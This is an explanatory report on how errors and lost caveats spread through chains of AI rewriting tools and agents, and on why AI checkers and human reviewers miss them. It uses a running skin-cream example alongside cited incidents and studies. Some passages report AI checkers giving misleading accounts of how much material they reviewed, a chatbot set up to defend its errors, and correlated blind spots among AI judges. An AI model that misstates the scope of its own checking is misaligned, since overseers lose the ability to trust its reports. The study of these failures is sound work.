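None of these teams was a plain chain in which each agent sees only the previous agent's text. The closest comparison is a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones. Every kind of team did worse at it than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. But teams and single agents had the same limit on total text, and the teams used much of theirs on messages to each other, a handicap that a rewriting chain does not have.

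A central checker also helps only if it checks the right thing. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2% of the failures and incorrect verification for another 9.1%. Most of the others came from poor system design or poor coordination between agents.

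Many of the checkers were superficial. For example, a checker might confirm that a program runs without testing whether it does what the user asked for. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal, task success rose by 15.6%. In the skin cream case, a superficial checker would approve "Clinically proven to stop itching" after checking only its spelling and length.

A checker can also mistake a confident tone for evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case from a forecasting experiment in which the later stages of a sequential chain of agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found anything substantive.

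### Why a second AI checker may add little

Suppose the company adds an AI checker at the end of the five-tool chain. The checker misses 20% of errors and raises no false alarms, and someone corrects every error it finds. The chance of an error in any one claim falls from 9.6% to 1.9%, and the chance of at least one error among 20 claims falls from 87% to 32%.

A second checker with the same miss rate appears to leave only 20% of that 20%, or 4% of the original errors. This is true only if the two checkers' misses are independent. If m is the share of errors that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors), then

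P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 20% and ρ = 0.5, the checkers together miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of errors. This is three times as many as if their misses were independent, and it raises the chance of at least one error among the 20 claims from 7% to 21%.

Correlation of this kind can arise when some errors are hard for every checker to detect. Imagine a batch of texts with 90 errors. No available checker can detect ten of them, and each checker misses a random 10% of the other 80. One checker misses an average of 18 errors (20%) and two together miss an average of 10.8 (12%), as in the calculation above. A third checker lowers the average only to about 10.1, and adding more checkers can't bring it below ten.

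*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this effect. The errors that survive the early checks are mostly the difficult ones, so later checks catch fewer errors than their average performance suggests. The problem is worse when the checker resembles the tool that wrote the text. The paper cites an earlier test of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when they were presented as someone else's.

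Measured correlations between different models' errors are often below 0.5 but still large enough to matter. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same set of claims. They both accepted 13.3% of the false ones, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not eliminate the shared errors.

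Singh and Pawar's experiments allow a similar calculation. The researchers planted 346 false numbers in financial reports and asked several models to find them without access to the sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If their misses had been independent, the two models would have missed about 23 of the same errors, but they missed 45, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. A single stronger model, Qwen3.5, also missed 45, so it would have worked as well alone as the two weaker models together.

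Larger panels run into the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This panel of nine judges is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation, ρ, would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

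Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

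These percentages are not values of ρ, because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong and do not measure how often that happens. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, if one wrong option is more tempting than the others. But the result matters for anyone who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, because two checkers that make the same mistake appear to confirm each other instead of alerting the user by disagreeing. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

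However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of other agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding tasks. If overlap means the number of errors both checkers made divided by the number at least one made, two independent checkers that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%, and two whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would overlap by 43%. By that measure, these newer models look closer to independent than to a correlation of 0.5.

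However, the errors in that study include false alarms as well as misses. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was often too strict, while the other two models sometimes overlooked missing steps. Checkers that err in opposite directions will have few errors in common. The strict checker protects the reader only if its rejection alone is enough to block the text, so a company that follows the majority verdict would lose that protection.

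Rerunning the same model can also turn up something new. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, reported a 52.2% overlap between the findings of two reviews by the same model. A lawyer who runs a brief past several chatbots, as one did in the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, may catch some errors this way. But if none of the chatbots looks up the cited cases, they can all approve the same invented quotation.

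### Giving the checker the source

In these experiments, comparing the text with a reliable reference during the process reduced errors the most. When Singh and Pawar ran their four-agent chain without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report. With a single check at the end, 58.4% remained. When a program compared the numbers with reference values after each handoff and passed corrections to the next agent, 16.2% remained.

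Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment does not fully support this, because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it detected. A company that checks the final text against the source and sends it back for correction could do much better than 58.4%. The setup was also unusually favourable to the program, because it checked numbers against available correct values, and no simple program can check for a missing "may" in the same way.

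There are still good reasons to check early. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, when they were still plain numbers that the program could match directly. All three checks, which were copies of the same program, together caught 76.9%. They would have caught about 89% if their misses had been independent. The third check caught only 10.7% of the original errors, partly because the earlier checks had left only about a quarter of them in the text.

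In about a third of the cases where the program caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong number but did not insert the right one, which left a gap in the report. An AI judge without access to the facts rated these reports less coherent than those checked only at the end (3.93 versus 4.44 out of 5). A company that chooses its tools by how well the final text reads could therefore remove the checks that make the text accurate.

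A checker also needs a source that does not depend on the text it is checking. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested AI systems on financial questions while corrupting the figures they relied on. With all the evidence corrupted, accuracy fell to zero, but the system's repeated answers agreed with each other as often as before because they all used the same wrong number. *FinVeriQA* also measured silent errors, which are wrong answers that nobody flagged. With no verification, every answer was a silent error. A checker that used the same corrupted evidence reduced the share to 65%, and one that traced the figures to an independent origin reduced it to 23%.

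In the skin cream example, a checker that compares the advertisement with the summary would find that they match. It would have to compare the advertisement with the researchers' report to notice that the trial never showed the cream stops itching.

Checking every claim this way can take a lot of resources, so some researchers try to check selectively. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a test of whether a panel of AI judges tends to miss the same false facts. When the risk is high, the system checks claims the panel has accepted a second time, against evidence. Yu and colleagues supplied retrieved documents to just one well-chosen agent, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more text than no retrieval. They didn't plant errors first, so their results show that evidence helps agents answer questions, but not that agents would use it to correct a mistake they had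 received.

Agents often fail to use contrary evidence even when they have it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced how errors spread in 95 failed runs of several agent systems. In Magentic-One, one of those systems, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error, but the agents did not act on it. Access to the source makes repair possible, but r can stay low if nothing forces the tool to compare its text with the source.

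An AI checker may also read only part of the material and give a misleading account of what it reviewed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined this in 1,200 runs with six models, half of which had to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Delegation increased the amount of material read, but reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading about their scope. A company that relies on an AI checker would therefore need a log of the documents the checker opened, as well as its verdict.

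## Why human handlers often fail to check

A company can ask a person, instead of an AI checker, to read the text before it goes out. To check it properly, that person needs the source text, time to compare the two, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a mistake. They also need the authority to stop publication, and they should know that AI has rewritten the text.

No handler in the skin cream example has all of these. The marketing assistant can open the trial report but may not understand the language. The agency has only the summary and may not know that an AI tool wrote it. The influencer can refuse to post the caption, but she has only the advertising copy to judge it by.

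### Time, competence and authority

A tool can rewrite a text in seconds, but checking the result carefully takes a person much longer. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, describes simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note. At that pace, an employee who received 40 such texts a day would need three hours to check them.

Nurses face similar pressure when two of them must verify a patient's medication. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the main reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. It also notes that a record of a completed check does not prove that the second nurse checked independently.

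Catching an error takes competence, even when the error looks obvious afterwards. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI-drafted notes described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in. This was a single error, but larger experiments also suggest that inexperienced reviewers are easier to mislead.

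A reviewer may also spot a problem and keep quiet. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites interview studies of medication checks that warn that people tend to defer to authority. A marketing assistant whose manager has already praised a summary might hesitate to question it.

Knowing that AI was involved can make reviewers more sceptical. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers who were given a wrong first opinion on a mammogram had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%). Someone who doesn't know that AI rewrote a text has no reason to apply this extra scepticism.

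### Polished text hides mistakes

Rachel Andrew, who works with a team of technical writers at Chrome, described a related problem in *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship* (February 2026). Experts' drafts used to need editing, but the writers could generally assume that the technical content was right. Now an expert may polish a draft with an AI tool and not notice that the tool has altered code or changed the meaning. The editor then receives a fluent draft from someone they trust, containing errors that the expert didn't write.

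Andrew's team therefore has to check basic facts, such as whether a software interface has the methods a draft lists. This takes more staff with enough technical knowledge to spot the errors.

Her account comes from one workplace, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar effect in an experiment. The researchers gave models essays that people had written in 2021 and asked them to edit only the grammar. The models still changed the meaning significantly. An expert who asks for a light polish may therefore not realize that the content needs checking again.

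Even people who have the source in front of them can miss plausible mistakes. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 beginners who wrote audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is happening in a video. They wrote some descriptions from scratch and edited AI drafts for others. By the study's measure, they kept 93% of the drafts from a tool that followed professional guidelines and 67% of those from a tool with a simple prompt.

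One draft for an origami video contained an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. Another draft misdescribed the position of a circle on a diagram of a neuron, and two of 15 editors changed the description. Both are examples of errors that most editors missed, so they do not give an overall detection rate. The editors were better at correcting more visible mistakes, such as a fold in the wrong direction.

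The drafts also affected whether people noticed missing information. Both AI drafts for a cooking video left out the baking powder, which appeared prominently on screen. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote from scratch included it, compared with five of the eight who edited the better draft and one of the six who edited the simpler one. A reviewer could similarly overlook a missing "in some adults", especially when busy fixing other problems.

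### Over-trust in automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

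| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. The product was simulated and its suggestions were wrong unusually often, so the figures can't predict how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

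Experience offered more protection in a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

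Both experiments involved images, but people can also rely too heavily on AI-written text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 participants several tasks and a chatbot set up to make errors. In one task, participants had 15 minutes to summarise a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot introduced 11 errors. People who retained few of the errors commonly started by reading the article carefully, a pattern the researchers never found in the groups that relied most on the chatbot.

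In a travel-planning task, the participants who relied most on AI often pasted whole paragraphs without editing them. In a quiz, researchers instructed a chatbot to defend its errors, and some participants hesitated and questioned it but then accepted its wrong answer. The study does not prove that reading the source first prevents mistakes, since careful people may both read the source first and make fewer mistakes.

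Handlers may be more tempted to trust the tool as a text moves further from its source. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

### Several reviewers who rely on each other

Adding reviewers should help if they check independently. But someone who knows a colleague has already checked a text may put in less effort. Psychologists call this social loafing.

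Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with 42 people who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects. The robot was right almost every time but missed five defects near the end. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, and those who worked after the robot found 3.3.

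The second group still looked at almost the entire surface of the boards and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they looked less attentively. If so, a log showing that a handler opened a document and scrolled to the end would not reveal the problem. The human check still reduced the robot's five misses to 1.7, but with the attention of someone working alone, only 0.8 would have remained.

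Cymek also describes an earlier experiment in which the second reader spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it. This did not happen when the first reviewer was less reliable. A company with a good reputation may therefore get less scrutiny from its agency.

One solution is to hide the first reviewer's findings from the second. In Cymek's experiments, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching, while those who could not see them showed no sign of social loafing. Pairs found more targets than individuals either way. Hiding the findings also avoids correlated errors between the reviewers, like those that weaken panels of AI checkers.

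### A false diagnosis in a patient's record

In 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the diagnosis had entered the man's medical record through a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health.

The summary appeared around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It listed chest pain, probable heart disease, type 2 diabetes, and drugs with their doses, but did not mention tonsillitis. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

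A human reviewer noticed the mistake and began to correct it. According to a National Health Service representative, the reviewer then got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The false diagnosis stayed in the record and presumably led to the screening invitation. A nurse questioned the diagnosis when the patient came for a routine blood test, and they found the AI summary in his notes.

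The reviewer knew enough to recognise the error and could change the record, but the check failed because the correction never reached the next person. A review procedure therefore has to cover the saved or published version as well as the draft on the reviewer's screen. Rechecking the saved record would have caught this mistake, and software that warned the reviewer about unsaved corrections might have too.

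The NHS representative called the incident a "one-off case of human error" and said that a person must review every document. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both explanations can be true, since the tool generated a false diagnosis and the reviewer failed to remove it.

The patient could recognise the error because he knew his own medical history. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, has found that patients are often the ones who notice mistakes by AI note-taking tools, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Someone who reads the skin cream advertisement has no such knowledge of the trial.

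### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her analysis of an air accident in which the autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification process, so it appeared that only the pilot could have failed.

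*Unsafe at any AUC* applies the idea to a nurse who has to supervise a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends drugs that are dangerous together, people blame the nurse for not catching the error. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) adds that the problem is especially likely when human oversight amounts to rubber-stamping. In the skin cream example, the company could name the influencer as the final reviewer without giving her the trial report. The company would then have someone to blame, but the caption would be no more accurate.

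Without a named reviewer, everyone can assume that someone else is checking. Cymek and colleagues note that social loafing is stronger when nobody can identify each person's contribution. Naming one person therefore gives them a reason to make an effort. A reviewer who had the source, the time and the authority to stop a text but never read it also deserves some of the blame. The case of a lawyer whom a court sanctions for invented citations therefore differs from the influencer's, because the lawyer could have looked them up.

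An experiment suggests that a named reviewer will feel less responsible without a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. An AI system limited them to one, two, four or six possible actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one option felt less responsible than those with more, but having two, four or six options made no significant difference.

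The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may not match how carefully they would check a text. Faas and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-choices" that give someone responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They argue that a person is morally responsible only if they helped cause the outcome and understood the situation well enough. The influencer meets only the first condition.

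### Reviews that catch more errors

People can find many errors when that is their main task and they know the subject. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports that contained planted errors, such as omissions and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%.

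*For the record* reports that review also helps in ordinary documentation, where it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

Warnings can direct a reviewer's attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three cases the advice contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case. Its diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other AI models, so an error that those models shared could still get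 a green light.

Some ways of prompting people to check a draft work better than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways to make people think before they accept AI-assisted writing. People who had to consider the AI's assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, while those who answered "what if" questions accepted them most often.

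Marking the changes can help a reviewer see where to look, but direct evidence on human readers is limited. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested AI judges instead. In one example, DeepSeek rejected an edit that only changed "often" to "always", but approved the same change inside a broader rewrite and called it minor. When given a checklist, it rejected the broader rewrite too. A human reviewer might also miss an important change among many harmless ones.

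Tracked changes, like an AI checker's comparison, have to start from the source text, not a later summary. They also don't replace fact-checking, as the faulty quotes in Rosenbaum's book showed.

A more reliable method is to link each claim to the passage that supports it. In a study with eight participants, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that people often fell back on keyword searches when supporting passages were missing or inadequate. A search for "itching" would find the right sentence in the trial report, but the reviewer would still have to notice the difference between "may reduce" and "stop".

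*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) tested a tool that arranges documents visually and links claims in an AI summary to highlighted evidence. Users checked summaries faster and more accurately with it than with a simpler layout that also gave access to the sources. *HoT* (2025) found that highlighted facts helped 63 students verify AI answers faster, but it cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

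For the skin cream caption, a claim-by-claim comparison could look like this:

| Question | Trial report | Caption | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the cream do? | "reduce itching" | "stop itching" | Larger effect |
| Who benefits? | "some adults" | Nobody specified | Missing limit |
| How certain is it? | "may" | "clinically proven" | Too much certainty |

The comparison takes a few minutes and requires little medical knowledge, but the agency and the influencer can do it only if the company sends them a readable copy of the trial report along with the text.

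## How an error loses its origin, and how to find the step that made it

A false claim can look better supported each time someone repeats it, even if nobody adds any evidence. In laundering, an unverified statement loses the marks of its origin and gains the authority of those who repeat it. The term comes from money laundering, which hides the source of illegal cash. A chain of rewriting tools can launder a statement even if nobody intends to deceive.

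### How a statement gains authority

In the skin cream example, laundering begins when the first two tools turn "may reduce" into "stops" and drop "in some adults". Hedges and attributions were also among the first details to disappear in the relay experiments. Someone who reads "Clinically tested. Stops itching." can't tell who ran the trial or how sure the researchers were.

The influencer then posts the caption under her own name, and followers who trust her other recommendations may trust this one too. The company's name also makes the caption more credible, because the company presumably keeps its trial results on file.

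Suppose a health magazine now reports that the cream is clinically proven to stop itching, "according to the manufacturer", and a pharmacy's website cites the magazine. Someone who looks up the claim finds a company, a magazine and a pharmacy that agree. But the magazine and the pharmacy got the claim from the company's caption, so their agreement adds no evidence. Panels of AI checkers have a similar weakness when their errors are correlated. To test the claim, a reader would have to follow the citations back to the trial report.

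### A summary that became a quotation

On April 14, 2026, The New York Times published an article about Canadian politics with a quotation that Pierre Poilievre, the leader of the Conservative Party, never said, as The Walrus' *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (2026) explains. The quotation had him calling members of parliament who had left his party "turncoats" and telling them to resign that night and run in by-elections the next day.

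According to the Times's correction, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, an AI tool summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The editors added that the reporter should have verified the tool's answer. The corrected article quotes a different speech, in which Poilievre proposed letting voters petition to remove a member who switches parties. The false quotation therefore changed his proposal as well as his wording.

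The quotation marks made the AI tool's interpretation look like a record of Pierre Poilievre's words. The reporter's byline and the newspaper's name then gave it more authority, and the article also ran in print on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

A reader named Iris looked up Poilievre's speeches from March, when he had supposedly made the remark, and couldn't find it. She asked the reporter about the quotation on social media the day after publication, and the Times corrected the article 16 days later. Iris could check the claim because a quotation has exact words, a speaker and an occasion. If the reporter had paraphrased the AI summary, Iris would have had much less to search for.

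### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. Hello Rayo's *MPs say political pressure may have influenced to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv* reported that the group, which brings together several public bodies, acted on advice from West Midlands Police. The police had referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

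The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that his force did not use AI and that one person had found the match through a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter quoted by Commsrisk, a website about risks in communications. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. According to Steerpike, a column in The Spectator, Guildford wrote that he had honestly believed the earlier explanation because others had told him it was true.

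The false match went from an AI tool into police material, and from there to officials and MPs. By the time Guildford gave evidence, its stated source had changed from Copilot to a Google search. This matters to anyone checking the claim, because a chatbot's answer, unlike a search result, may have no page behind it that they can open.

Inspectors who reviewed the police's assessment received about 200 documents from the police, the city council and other bodies, according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, an interim letter from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. If the police had attached the Copilot answer to the claim, anyone who received the material could have seen where the match came from.

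The invented match cannot explain the ban by itself. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) also criticises the police for relying on an inaccurate account of disorder at an earlier match in Amsterdam. LBC reported that MPs found the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". The committee could not rule out that political pressure influenced the decision.

### Using a tool to avoid blame

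Laundering a statement is different from "agency laundering", a term that Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), use for obscuring one's own moral responsibility. By their definition, a person launders their agency when five conditions hold:

1. The person is morally responsible for some matter.
2. They ensure that another person, process or tool helps cause what happens.
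3. They present that other person, process or tool as neutral, reliable or otherwise trustworthy.
4. This obscures how far they themselves caused the result.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happened.

Rubel and colleagues illustrate this with a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself but wants to avoid the anger of colleagues who teach it. So she appoints a committee of people she knows also want to abolish it, and tells her critics that the committee made the decision.

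The skin cream company would do something similar if it chose a copywriting tool because the tool exaggerates, called the tool reliable, and then blamed it for the caption. The chair acts deliberately, but none of the five conditions requires an intention to deceive, so a company might meet them just by routinely answering complaints with "the AI wrote it".

The influencer's position is different because, in Rubel and colleagues' account, moral responsibility requires access to the relevant information, and she has no access to the trial report. The Times case also shows why the two kinds of laundering need separate names. The newspaper had given an AI summary the authority of a quotation, but in the correction its editors wrote that the reporter should have checked, rather than using the tool as an excuse.

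### How much of the spread people have documented

Both incidents ended with a correction, but the law professor Eldar Haber worries about errors that nobody corrects. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), he argues that AI fabrications spread through courts, universities and governments until people can no longer tell them from real knowledge. For example, a lawyer cites an invented case, other lawyers copy the citation, and each repetition makes the case look more like settled law.

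He argues that AI errors spread in a way human errors rarely do. A lawyer who misreads a case usually makes a mistake of their own, but a model can give the same invented case to lawyers at several firms, who then appear to confirm each other independently.

Much of his evidence covers only the start of this process. By March 2026, a public database listed 979 cases worldwide in which courts had identified AI-generated citations. In US federal courts, the number of filings with fabricated citations rose from three in 2023 to 56 by early July 2025. These figures show that invented cases often enter court filings, but not how often a later brief or judgment repeats them.

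Haber also searched for federal decisions from 1980 to 2022 in which a court sanctioned lawyers for citing nonexistent cases, and found none. His search required the word "nonexistent", so it could have missed decisions that called a case "fictitious" or "fabricated".

The journal PLOS ONE retracted an article after finding 18 references that nobody could verify. In May 2025, a White House health commission published a report with invented sources, probably generated by AI, and later replaced it with a revised version. Both cases show that fabricated references can get into academic or official publications, but not that later research or policy relied on them.

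Some of Haber's examples do show errors spreading. Fifteen newspapers published AI-written sports stories with placeholder text because they had all used the same feed. Researchers examined 576,000 AI-written code samples and found that up to 21.7% of the packages (ready-made pieces of code) that the models recommended did not exist. When the researchers repeated their requests, the models consistently repeated 43% of the invented names. In a separate case, someone uploaded a package under an invented name, and users downloaded it thousands of times before anyone noticed.

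The software examples support Haber's claim that a model can give many people the same error. But software repositories count downloads automatically, and no similar count exists for copying between legal briefs.

Haber concedes that the effect is hard to prove, since catching an error prevents anyone from learning how far it would have spread. He offers no method for measuring it. He is right that a lack of known cases does not mean there are none, but it isn't evidence that there are many. A better test would be to search later documents for fabrications that courts have already identified.

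### Finding the first faulty version

A company that has kept every version of a text can find the step that introduced an error without reading all the versions. Suppose a text has gone through 16 steps, and the source is correct but version 16 contains a false claim. If the error stays in the text once it appears, the company can rule out half of the steps by comparing version 8 with the source.

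The table shows the search when the error entered at step 11.

| Comparison | Version checked | Result | First faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Correct | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | Faulty | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | Correct | 11 or 12 |
| 4 | 11 | Faulty | 11 |

Each comparison halves the number of possible steps, so a search through n versions takes at most log₂ n comparisons, rounded up. Sixteen versions take at most four comparisons, while reading them in order might take 15. A thousand versions take at most ten. Programmers call this halving method bisection and use it to find the change that broke a program.

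The search can identify the wrong step if an error is removed and later reintroduced. For example, a tool might introduce a false claim at step 3, an editor might remove it at step 9, and another tool might introduce it again at step 13. Version 8 is faulty, so the search moves to the earlier half and identifies step 3. But the published error came from step 13, because the editor had already removed the earlier one.

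This is less of a problem with lost caveats, because later tools rarely restore them. It is more likely when some editors in the chain can see the source.

Gradual changes are harder to trace because it is unclear when the text became faulty. In the radiology example, a report moved from "could be" to "may be present" to "are present". The search would find the step where the text first failed the checker's standard. A stricter checker would blame an earlier step, given the same versions.

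A text can also contain several errors that need separate searches. In the skin cream chain, the summariser added "stops" at step 2 and the caption tool added "proven" at step 6. Someone who searches only for the first version that overstates the trial will blame the summariser and miss the caption tool.

A single mistaken comparison sends the search into the wrong half of the versions. If a checker judges each version correctly 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of four correct comparisons in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It is therefore worth checking the final answer by comparing the versions immediately before and after the suspected step.

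Finding the edit that introduced an error requires the intermediate versions of the text. If the agency has kept only the text it received and the text it sent, the company can trace the error to the agency but not to a particular edit within it.

### Asking AI to find the faulty step

An error is often harder to trace through an AI agent's work than through a series of finished texts. Agents look things up, do calculations and send each other messages, so there may be no complete draft to compare with the source at each step. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution" and have tried to automate it with language models.

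Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Experts labelled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step. The original study tested whether a language model could find these by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or narrowing it down by halves. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the original study's results for finding the exact step as close to random guessing.

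Newer models and methods are better at finding the step that made the error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Its method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where their information came from and how later steps used it. Finally, a model judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

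In one example, an agent found a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent used the table to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists, but missed *Demon Slayer*. Step 19, the final step, gave the answer as five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error, because the table contained the right information and step 19 only repeated the wrong count. A company could make the same argument about the skin cream, where the trial report was accurate and the influencer's tool received a claim that was already false.

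Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with the three original methods on Who&When and on a set of text-based runs from its successor, *Who&When Pro*. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the language model GLM-5.2.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
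| Halving | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

The higher scores on *Who&When Pro* may partly reflect how the researchers made it. They replayed the start of successful runs exactly and then inserted an error, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. An inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes on its own. The results on Who&When are probably a better guide to ordinary failures, and even DeFA missed the exact step there almost half the time.

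Finding roughly where an error began is much easier than finding the exact step. On Who&When, DeFA came within three steps of the correct step in 71.7% of cases, and reading the whole log at once did so in 68.5%. That helps an engineer with a 100-step log, but in a six-step rewriting chain, an answer that may be three steps off could point to the wrong company.

### Full logs and disagreements about blame

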